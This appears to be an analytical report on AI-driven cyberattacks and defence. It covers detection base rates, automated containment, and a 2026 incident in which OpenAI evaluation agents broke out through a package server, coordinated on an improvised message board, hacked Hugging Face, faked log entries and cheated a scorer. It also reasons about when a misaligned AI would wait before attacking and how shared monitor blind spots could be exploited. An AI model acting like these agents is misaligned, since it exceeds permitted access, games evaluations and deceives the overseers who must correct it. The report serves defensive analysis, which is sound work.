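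Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps a further set at another site in case it loses a data centre. The restoration took about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, so the technical work accounted for little of the delay.

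Recovery saved PocketOS, and Schwartau's formula leaves recovery out. The deletion finished before the defenders could respond, but they suffered only a bad weekend. Recovery worked because somebody had already put a copy where the command could not reach it, which is a form of hardening. PocketOS was also lucky in what was deleted. On Railway's help forum, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had wiped a database asked for the same rescue. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of deletion. An attacker that wanted to destroy the data would look for a kind of deletion that Railway could not reverse. Mandiant found ransomware gangs already doing this in 2025, finding and deleting backups before making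 their demands.

Railway's main remedy was to extend its 48-hour delay on deletions. The delay already applied to deletions requested on its website, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. The delay now covers both. Abdelwahab describes the policy as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This is the time lock at the last step. It works however quickly the agent acts, and with it Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough.

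A hold like this works only if somebody notices the deletion before the hold expires. People notice a missing database quickly because their work stops. But if an intruder deleted only old backups, nobody might look at them for weeks. A 48-hour hold is also much shorter than the median dwell time of 14 days.

### Can defenders automate the response?

If attackers work at machine speed, defenders can try to do the same. Software that raises an alarm can also disconnect the suspect computer, suspend the account or cut off part of a network within seconds. Notifying somebody and waiting for them to arrive took seven of Schwartau's nine minutes and ten seconds, and automatic containment removes both steps. The British Library's monitoring software automatically imposed a more limited block, but staff reversed it.

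Michael Vallas of Goldilock Secure, which sells equipment for disconnecting networks, argues that an alert should immediately trigger a physical disconnection of the most important systems, through hardware that no software command can override. By the time staff have reviewed an alert and escalated it, he says, an agent may already have reached the backups. Using hardware would help because an intruder that controls the network could reverse a disconnection made in software. Vallas gives no figures on how often such a system would disconnect the wrong thing.

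It might not have helped PocketOS either. The agent used a valid credential to send one valid command, and disconnecting the agent after Railway received that command would have changed nothing. To stop it, software would have had to check the command before carrying it out. Such a check is a barrier, so when an attack consists of a single action, a response fast enough to stop it is a form of hardening.

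Automation can help considerably against attacks with several steps, even if it makes detection worse. Suppose the defenders, to avoid false alarms, let the software act only on strong evidence, which lowers their chance of catching each step from 10% to 5%. If the software then contains the attacker within seconds, catching any one of the ten steps is enough to interrupt the attack. It would interrupt about 40% of attacks with six-minute steps, while the human team that took six hours to respond interrupted none.

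The price is the cost of being wrong. Vallas concedes that some systems are the lifeblood of a business, which would switch them off only if waiting were worse than "going dark for an hour or a day". A simple calculation indicates where the line falls. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss if defenders ignore a real attack, and C the cost of disconnecting something by mistake. Disconnecting makes sense when

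p × L > (1 − p) × C

If an attack would cost £1 million and wrongly isolating a laptop costs £1,000, the software should act on any alarm with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If the response is to shut down a payment system, and doing so wrongly costs £500,000, the alarm needs at least a 33% chance of being real. So organisations can automate the isolation of laptops and ordinary accounts quite freely, but have good reason to hesitate over the systems that an attacker most wants to reach. The calculation assumes that intruders don't set off alarms on purpose. An intruder that learned what triggers a disconnection could use it to make the defenders shut down their own hospital or bank.

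Some of this hesitation comes from not deciding in advance what to do. Schwartau saw companies come to a near standstill during attacks because they had no policy. He recommended that managers agree beforehand that if condition A occurs, the administrator carries out reaction B and telephones them afterwards. Software can follow such a rule too, and managers can debate the harm of a false alarm when there is no emergency.

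The work left for people mostly comes after containment. They have to find out how the intruder got in, check that it left nothing behind, and decide when to reconnect. At PocketOS, somebody had to discover that a usable backup existed. This work may take days, but the delay is less dangerous if the containment holds, because the attacker makes no progress in the meantime.

Defenders can also use human slowness to their advantage. Requiring a person to approve a deletion or a large payment adds to P, even if the AI can do everything else in seconds, whereas requiring approval for a disconnection adds to R and helps the attacker. Approval for hard-to-reverse actions, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, works best where such actions are rare. Few businesses could hold every outgoing file for two days or have someone approve each one, so an agent trying to copy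 data out, whether stolen records or its own software, will usually face a much shorter wait than one trying to delete data.

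## Can defenders notice an AI that hides or waits?

Software that can disconnect a computer within seconds is no use if nothing triggers it. A misaligned AI could avoid triggering it by hiding the traces of an attack while carrying it out, as skilled human intruders do. It could also hide its intent by doing its assigned work properly, and nothing suspicious, until it expected an attack to succeed. Better monitoring helps against an AI that is hiding its traces, but one that is only waiting may not have left any yet.

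### Why most alarms are false

Intruders' traces are hard to spot even when they make no effort to hide them, because almost all network activity is harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office whose computers record a million log entries a day. The office suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves about ten entries, so about 20 of the million entries are hostile.

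Suppose a detector flags all 20, but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless entries. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the 20 real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. If its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, it raises ten false alarms a day, and 20 alarms out of 30, or 67%, are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of events that are hostile, d is the share of hostile events that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Because b is so small, f matters far more than d. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that catches every hostile entry is right 2% of the time, and one that catches only half of them is right 1% of the time.

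Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also mentions old security lore that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the staff are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

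Attacks by a misaligned AI would presumably be much rarer than two a day. If the office had 20 hostile entries a year, the better of the two detectors would still raise ten false alarms a day, and only about 0.5% of its alarms would be real. To get that share back to 67%, the defenders would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 36 million.

Defenders can do better by combining detectors. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of hostile entries and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and the alarm sounds only when both flag the same entry. In Axelsson's original office, they would catch about ten of the 20 hostile entries and raise one false alarm a day, so about 91% of alarms would be real. This assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, the same assumption behind the 65% chance of noticing a ten-step attack.

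### Intruders who stayed for years

Government hackers have shown that this assumption can fail badly. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group used stolen accounts and the administration tools already installed on its victims' machines, so its activity looked much like the work of their own staff. The agencies judged that it was mainly preparing to disrupt essential services in a future crisis, rather than spying.

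In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence officers inserted malicious code into an official update for a network-management program used by thousands of organisations, including US government departments. Customers installed the code themselves, from a supplier they trusted. In December 2020, CISA reported that the break-ins dated back to at least March of that year, which means the attackers had gone undetected for about nine months. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating a theft of its own tools.

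These cases are famous because they were extreme, and Mandiant's median for espionage is much shorter, at 122 days. But neither group had to beat its victims' detectors one at a time, because an intruder who uses familiar software can evade every detector that looks for unfamiliar software.

### When detectors fail together

In the ten-step example, defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each step, which gives them a 65% chance of noticing the attack. Now suppose that in 30% of cases the intruder has a method that none of the detectors can pick up. The defenders have no chance in those cases and their usual 65% chance in the rest, so the share of attacks they notice falls to 46% (0.7 × 0.65).

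| Steps in the attack | Chance of noticing, independent detectors | Chance of noticing, shared blind spot in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 30 | 96% | 67% |
| 50 | 99% | 70% |

Independent detectors will almost certainly catch an intruder that has to take enough steps. With the shared blind spot, the chance of catching it never rises above 70%, however many steps it takes. Better detectors with the same blind spot have the same limit. Doubling the chance of noticing each step to 20% raises the chance of catching the intruder within ten steps to only 62%, compared with 89% with independent detectors.

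Part of the fall from 65% to 46% occurs simply because the blind spot lowers the average chance of noticing a step from 10% to 7%. If better detection in the other cases brought the average back to 10%, defenders would notice 55% of ten-step attacks, though the ceiling would still be 70%.

Defenders may not know this ceiling exists. If they practise against colleagues who use well-known methods, they will measure the 10% but not the 30%. The remedy is to add a detector that works on a different principle, such as a telephone call to confirm a payment, which doesn't depend on the network. An AI that understood its surroundings well would look for whatever the remaining detectors had in common. It might also have authorised access to the logs they all rely on.

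### The case for putting detection first

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think governments and companies should respond to these difficulties by prioritizing the detection of hostile AI agents. They divide defence into four jobs: slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, hardening targets, detecting attacks, and disrupting the attackers. They single out detection partly because the other work depends on it. Nobody can shut down the computers an attacking agent runs on without first finding them. Researchers also know very little about what such agents look like in action, so governments can't tell how common these attacks are or how much to spend on stopping them.

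Detecting a hostile AI will be hard. Many detectors rely on recognising things seen in earlier attacks, such as a piece of code or a hacker's habits, but Google has already documented malware that uses an AI model to rewrite its entire code every hour. As companies give more of their routine computer administration to AI agents, a hostile agent can use the same tools as the legitimate ones. An attacker can also split the work between models from different companies, so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious.

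Their proposal, "detection-in-depth", combines detectors that differ in what they monitor and who runs them. Agents that deal with power companies and other critical infrastructure would carry a hard-to-forge identifier. Companies and governments would pool their warnings through a new international exchange, which might let them piece together an attack that had been split up. Within a network, defenders would set up honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders.

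Honeypots address Axelsson's problem particularly well. No employee has any reason to open a decoy file or log on to a decoy server, so the detector has few harmless events to flag by mistake, and even a modest detector is useful. A decoy credential might have caught the PocketOS agent as it searched unrelated files for a working credential. Honeypots also catch an intruder who uses only familiar tools, because the detector responds to any use of the decoy, whatever tools are involved. However, an intruder that recognises the decoy can avoid it, and a waiting AI would have no reason to go near it.

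Mittelsteadt and colleagues also explain why detection and hardening are more useful together. They cite Andrew Lohn's modelling of attackers who learn from their failures. Even a barrier that such an attacker eventually gets past forces it to make several attempts, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. If every step of the ten-step attack took three tries, defenders would have 30 chances instead of ten, and would notice 96% of attacks if their detectors were independent. This supports the claim that response and recovery work best behind strong hardening. However, the 70% ceiling still applies, and these proposals are designed for agents that people have sent to attack somebody. A power company could use an identifier to learn which agent it was dealing with, but not whether a properly registered agent had goals of its own.

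### Attack tests with nobody watching

It is hard to say how well current AI systems hide, because in the best-known tests nobody was trying to detect them. In one of these tests, which two models completed in April 2026, the AI had to carry out a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the test and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and it promised future tests with active monitoring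 and real-time incident response.

Its next major test, announced on 1 December 2026, had only partial defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Software on its machines automatically blocked some suspicious activity, but the company had no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

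AISI had switched off the two successful models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Still, they found a way through a hardened network on their own, which no earlier model had done in AISI's tests.

The timings are more encouraging for defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. A team that needed six hours to respond could have stopped the median GPT-6.2 run if it had noticed anything in the first nine hours. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, so the same team would have been too late to stop it even if an alarm had sounded at the start. In Mathur's report, AISI says that a real attacker would also have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team actively monitoring and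 responding". Zero Energy gives some indication of whether the models could outpace such a team, but very little indication of whether they could avoid it.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. That is true, but the test had no security team, so it could not have shown whether a model could evade one. Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. Many of those companies don't have a capable security team.

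Other researchers have included defenders, though on a smaller scale. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders. One defender took 32 minutes to detect the intrusion and 48 to contain it fully. Another, like Capita's staff, had an early warning but did not make good use of it. It failed to change the stolen passwords, left its monitoring on the default settings and locked itself out. The attacker copied the network's stored password data an hour and 44 minutes into that exercise, then took over the central server.

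In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that AI attackers could alter their code to get past the defences on a machine, but left warning signals when defences put them under pressure. Those attackers were older than the Astra models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later report from the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking skills. It reports that the newer model scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but only 52% for evasion, up from 51%. If this pattern lasts, AI systems will get better at breaking in faster than they get better at hiding, and detection will become relatively more valuable. However, the comparison covers only two models, and scores on short exercises don't show how likely a model is to stay hidden for months.

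All of these systems were told to attack. None of the tests could reveal whether a system would choose to attack, or when.

### Would a misaligned AI wait?

A misaligned AI has a reason to hide its goals, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered them. A failed attack would reveal those goals, so the AI does better to behave well while people give it more access, and to wait until an attack is likely to succeed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the sudden switch from cooperation to attack a "treacherous turn".

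If this is right, a clean record is only limited evidence of safety. Suppose that before deploying a system, its developers think there is an 80% chance that it is safe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and impatient, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. An impatient system would have a 90% chance of giving itself away within a year, and a patient one would have no chance of doing so. After a year without incident, the chance that the system is impatient has fallen to about 1%, while the chance that it is patient has risen slightly to 11%. The total chance of misalignment has dropped from 20% to 12%, so the developers have good reason to feel safer, but almost all of the remaining risk is that the system is patient, which another year of observation would not reveal.

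This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that organisations will give AI important work only after it has proved itself on less important work. A system that waits to misbehave would pass each trial and gain more access each time.

Waiting also has costs for the AI, however. Developers replace their models often, and a system that waits may not be around when the good opportunity comes. Let q be its chance of success if it acts now, Q its chance later, and s the chance that it will still be in place by then. If it cares only about succeeding, and a failed attempt would end its chances, it should wait only when

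s × Q > q

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts today and a 60% chance if it acts in a year. If it has a 20% chance of still running then, waiting gives it a 12% chance of success, so it waits. If it has only a 5% chance of still running, waiting gives it a 3% chance, so it does better to act now, despite a 95% chance of failure. Replacing AIs frequently could therefore lead them to act while defenders can still defeat them. This would not work if the AI expected its successor to share its goals, because the successor could make the attempt later.

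A system could also misjudge its chances of success. It can't rehearse an attack on the real world, and it may not know which defences exist, how people would react or which apparent openings are real. Developers can exploit this uncertainty by staging opportunities to misbehave. If 49 out of 50 apparent opportunities were staged, an AI that couldn't tell them apart would have a 98% chance of revealing itself the first time it acted. Developers have reported models that notice when they are being tested or that evade monitoring, so this method is weaker than that figure suggests.

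There will also be many AI systems, and they may not coordinate. If 100 misaligned systems each had an independent 2% chance of attacking too early, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did, which would give people a warning. But this calculation again assumes independence. A hundred copies of one model would probably make similar decisions, so they might all wait. The argument is stronger when the systems come from different companies and have different goals, since a system that expects a rival to move first has less reason to wait.

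Early failed attempts therefore seem quite plausible, and people would know much more about the danger after seeing several. But these attempts would be a biased sample, because the systems that act early are the ones that are impatient or overestimate their chances. If developers changed their training until such attempts stopped, they might make their systems safe, or they might remove only the ones that act early.

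A waiting AI is harder to detect the less it still needs to do before it attacks. Volt Typhoon had to break into its victims' networks and keep its access, and investigators eventually found signs of that. An AI that had to steal credentials or copy itself elsewhere before it could succeed would also have to take some risks in advance, giving defenders some of their ten chances to notice. If an AI's owners had already given it the credentials and put it in charge of the systems it wanted, it would have no preparations to hide, and defenders might see no sign of the attack until its final step.

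## How well did detection and response work in the AI incidents of 2026?

In AISI's tests, AI systems attacked networks that no security team was watching. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and then into Hugging Face. This was an accidental but fuller test of detection and response, because both companies had monitoring software. Both later published detailed timelines of what the agents did and when somebody noticed.

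The agents that reached Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI gave them no direct internet access and meant to keep them apart, but it let them fetch software from a shared package server on its research network. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Problems with the package server began two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

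### Three warnings at OpenAI

On 12 May an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a missing file and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI did not allow. Detection was very fast, but OpenAI mentions no response.

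On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the right evaluation and worked out that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

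False alarms cannot explain the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI's responders had found malicious activity and knew where it came from, whereas the British Library staff who reopened the intruder's account had looked for malicious activity and found none. The alarm was almost certainly real, and stopping a test disrupts much less than shutting down a payment system. The responders must have thought that the loss from letting the test continue was very small. Perhaps, because it was a hacking test, they took the agent's hacking as a sign that the test was working.

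The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their activity crashed the server late on 4 July. The outage led responders to an unauthorised account and to changes only an administrator could have made. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running five and a half hours later. It blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

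The server repair was quick and thorough. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board, although a team had seen it in May and the responders had seen it again on 27 June. Replacing the server removed the agents' messages but not what the agents had learned. The research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the board was open, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of its training runs. Restoring a server from a clean copy normally removes an intruder's changes, but here the intruder was OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI gave it access again when it restarted the tests.

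### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents next targeted Hugging Face, which had none of these warnings. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, they extracted confidential data from one of its machines. The times below come from OpenAI's list of events, except those for the administrator access and the final action, which come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the technology company noze.

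| What happened | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|
| Agents post Hugging Face's working credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
| Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11½ hours |
| Agents gain administrator access to several groups of machines | 18 hours |
| Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |
| Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 58 hours |

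The attack had several critical detection points, one for each kind of harm. A team that could respond within an hour of the first leak would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but would still have had ten hours before the agents ran a command. A team that needed a full day would have lost control of the machines but could still have saved the source code. Hugging Face took the whole weekend, which is still much faster than the median in Mandiant's cases. An attacker working at the pace of the Capita intruder would barely have started by then.

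The wider campaign began on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face, and the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from it. On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. The intruder's dilemma implies that an attack with so many actions should be almost impossible to miss. If defenders had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing each of the roughly 12,700 actions recorded from 11 to 13 July, and the chances were independent, they would miss all of them about three times in a million.

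According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. Most of the agents' actions failed, and the company says the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of the failed ones, in the technical timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is a new form of Axelsson's problem, because the agents' own failures helped to hide the attack.

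Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives a more flattering account, in which AI software that sorts security alerts connected the signals and exposed the break-in. Both accounts can be true if the software made the connection late. The company changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that serious alerts did not always get through that quickly before, though it does not say that the weekend slowed it down. Schwartau had warned in 1998 about weekend delays of this kind.

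Once people were involved, the response went well. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and brought in outside investigators. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its first attempt to analyse the attack, so it used an openly available model on its own computers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. The analysis mattered for removing the agents as well as understanding them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered, because the agents had encoded their traffic. A company that replaced only the credentials found in that first search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

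### How OpenAI found out

By Monday afternoon Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its network, but it could not switch them off because it did not know whose they were. They kept running at OpenAI for six more days. The attacker remained unidentified for about a week, according to a Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

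Slow identification is itself dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. During that week, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that they did.

OpenAI caught its agents because they attacked OpenAI again. On 13 July they had taken administrator control of the rebuilt package server. On 19 July agents running on a different research model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control. At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the runs.

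As at Capita, the time was lost in reacting to the alert. Responders took five and a half hours to step in, and the agents kept working in the meantime. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's monitoring tool. After about four hours they had full control of one of the underlying machines. They completed their assigned ExploitGym challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the responders stepped in.

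Nobody had yet connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*). Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. If they had found it by 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, sharing evidence that day could have revealed the connection three days sooner.

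OpenAI's containment on 20 July came 55 days after the sighting in May, 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after responders found the first administrator-level compromise.

| What the agents did | When somebody noticed | When defenders cut off the access |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through the package server, 26 May | About the same time | 5 July, after 40 days |
| Took control of the package server, 26 June | Scan noticed 27 June, takeover recognised 5 July | 5 July, after 9 days |
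| Reached the internet through the rebuilt server, 8 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, after 12 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 13 July, after 2 days |
| Took control of the rebuilt server, 13 July | 19 July | 20 July, after 7 days |

In the first two rows, somebody noticed within about a day, but the access lasted more than a week in the June incident and weeks in the other. In the third and fifth rows, nobody noticed for days. Hugging Face, which knew nothing about the agents, found them faster than OpenAI, which was running them and recording their reasoning. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff and much less on research tests like this one.

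The public learned of the incidents later than either security team. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after ending it, without knowing the cause, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI described the events of May and June at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, 71 days after its team had first seen the forbidden internet access. Until then, other companies that ran agents in a similar way could not learn from the early signs. Those signs might have helped them, because agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

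### What the agents wanted

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' actions and reasoning during the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

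The agents were trying to get a passing score. Some of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use can't do what the task requires. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have handed in the answers on the first night.

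This motive shaped what the agents hid and from whom. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent consider falsifying its record, its aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The agents didn't try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. They also used an OpenAI server to coordinate the whole attack, in messages that the company's staff could have opened at any time.

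The agents did make some progress towards hiding, however. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials and easy to spot, though the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the company means other attempts or other logs. Either way, the agents had developed a technique within days that could be used to deceive people, even though they had no interest in doing so.

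The transcripts also show that the attack had weakened before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by early that morning the eleven most important coordinators were all gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. The number of recorded actions halved from Saturday to Sunday and fell further on Monday. The remaining agents could still do damage, and took the source code on Monday. Nobody knows how well Hugging Face would have done against the full group.

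The remaining agents hardly resisted. When their stolen credentials stopped working, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. A human intruder would have realized that somebody had found them, and might have hurried to use whatever access they still had.

### Small damage and missed warnings

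The break-in did only modest harm given how deep it went. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with hacking tests such as ExploitGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that people download. The agents also copied four of its private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, internal messaging and private network. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised code changes, noze reports, but OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change that never went into use. The agent's version had since been deleted, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

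Both companies contained a kind of attack that was new to them, repaired their systems and published what they had learned, which can be read as resilience working as it should. But the outcome was also partly due to the agents' interest in exam answers. They had administrator access at a company whose files run on other people's computers, and they used it to look for clues about a scorer. As with earlier human attackers, limited aims may explain much of the outcome.

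A better argument for optimism is that OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the damage was done. It had seen them on three occasions by 5 July, and any of these could have led it to protect Hugging Face. Because people saw the signs but did too little about them, OpenAI could start by changing its rules instead of having to invent new ways to detect trouble.

OpenAI has promised to use software to check the reasoning and actions of its frontier models during training, testing and everyday use, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and adding decoys to catch agents that go where they shouldn't.

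The rule about pausing is the most important of these changes. Faster paging would have made no difference on 27 June, because the responders had already investigated and understood the alert. Under the new rule, they would have had to decide only whether the alert was false, which it plainly was not, rather than whether the agents' behaviour was dangerous enough to justify stopping them. On 19 July, a pause within an hour would have stopped the agents before they read the stored passwords.

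A pause can still fail if the work resumes too soon. OpenAI stopped on 5 July, then restarted two days later without understanding why its agents kept attacking the server. Its new procedure will specify who must approve a restart, which will help if that person has heard from everyone who saw something odd. Bringing those reports together can be hard. The three warnings probably shared a weakness, since if each had had an independent 50% chance of leading OpenAI to the underlying problem, it would have missed all three only one time in eight. Staff were used to treating strange behaviour by a model as a research matter and a compromised server as a security matter, and OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories.

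OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its searches in response, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch the next set of agents, which may misbehave in some other way. Outsiders have not tested the claim. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to judge its safeguards or response, and the account of who saw which alert and what they decided comes from OpenAI.

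A bigger problem is that all of these repairs suit an AI that behaves as these agents did. They scanned the network noisily enough to set off an alarm, crashed a server through overuse and wrote down their intentions. An AI that wanted to keep its access would have had reason to avoid all three. If it had used the administrator account sparingly after 26 June, there might have been no outage on 4 July to bring the responders back. It would also have had better uses for Hugging Face's credentials than searching for a scorer, and would not have mistaken a lock-out for a busy server.

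One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it "might be the last one we get". The second claim is a guess, since impatient or overconfident systems may well keep giving themselves away. But OpenAI had an unusual amount of warning, over six weeks, from agents that were not hiding from the people who could have stopped them. It still learned what had happened at Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords.

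## Can a misaligned AI be contained and removed once it is found?

OpenAI ended its part of the July attack by stopping its own test runs. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its network but could not stop them, because they were running on another company's computers. If an AI had copied itself to machines whose owners did not know it was there, every defender would likewise be able to shut it out of their own network but not stop it from running.

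### While the AI is still on its developer's computers

An AI model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until a computer runs it. A developer that controls the computer can stop the AI with a command or, if an agent has taken over the machine, by cutting the power. The obstacles are mostly human, because staff have to conclude that the AI's behaviour justifies stopping it, somebody needs the authority to order it, and the company has to accept the consequences. In June OpenAI's responders understood their alert but let the test continue.

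The loss from stopping a misaligned AI depends on how much the developer has to shut down. Ending one agent's run wastes a few hours of work. But every other copy of the model has the same weights and may behave the same way, so the developer may have to stop them all after a serious incident. If the model is a product that earns $500 million a year, each day without it costs the developer about $1.4 million in revenue, and customers who depend on it may lose more.

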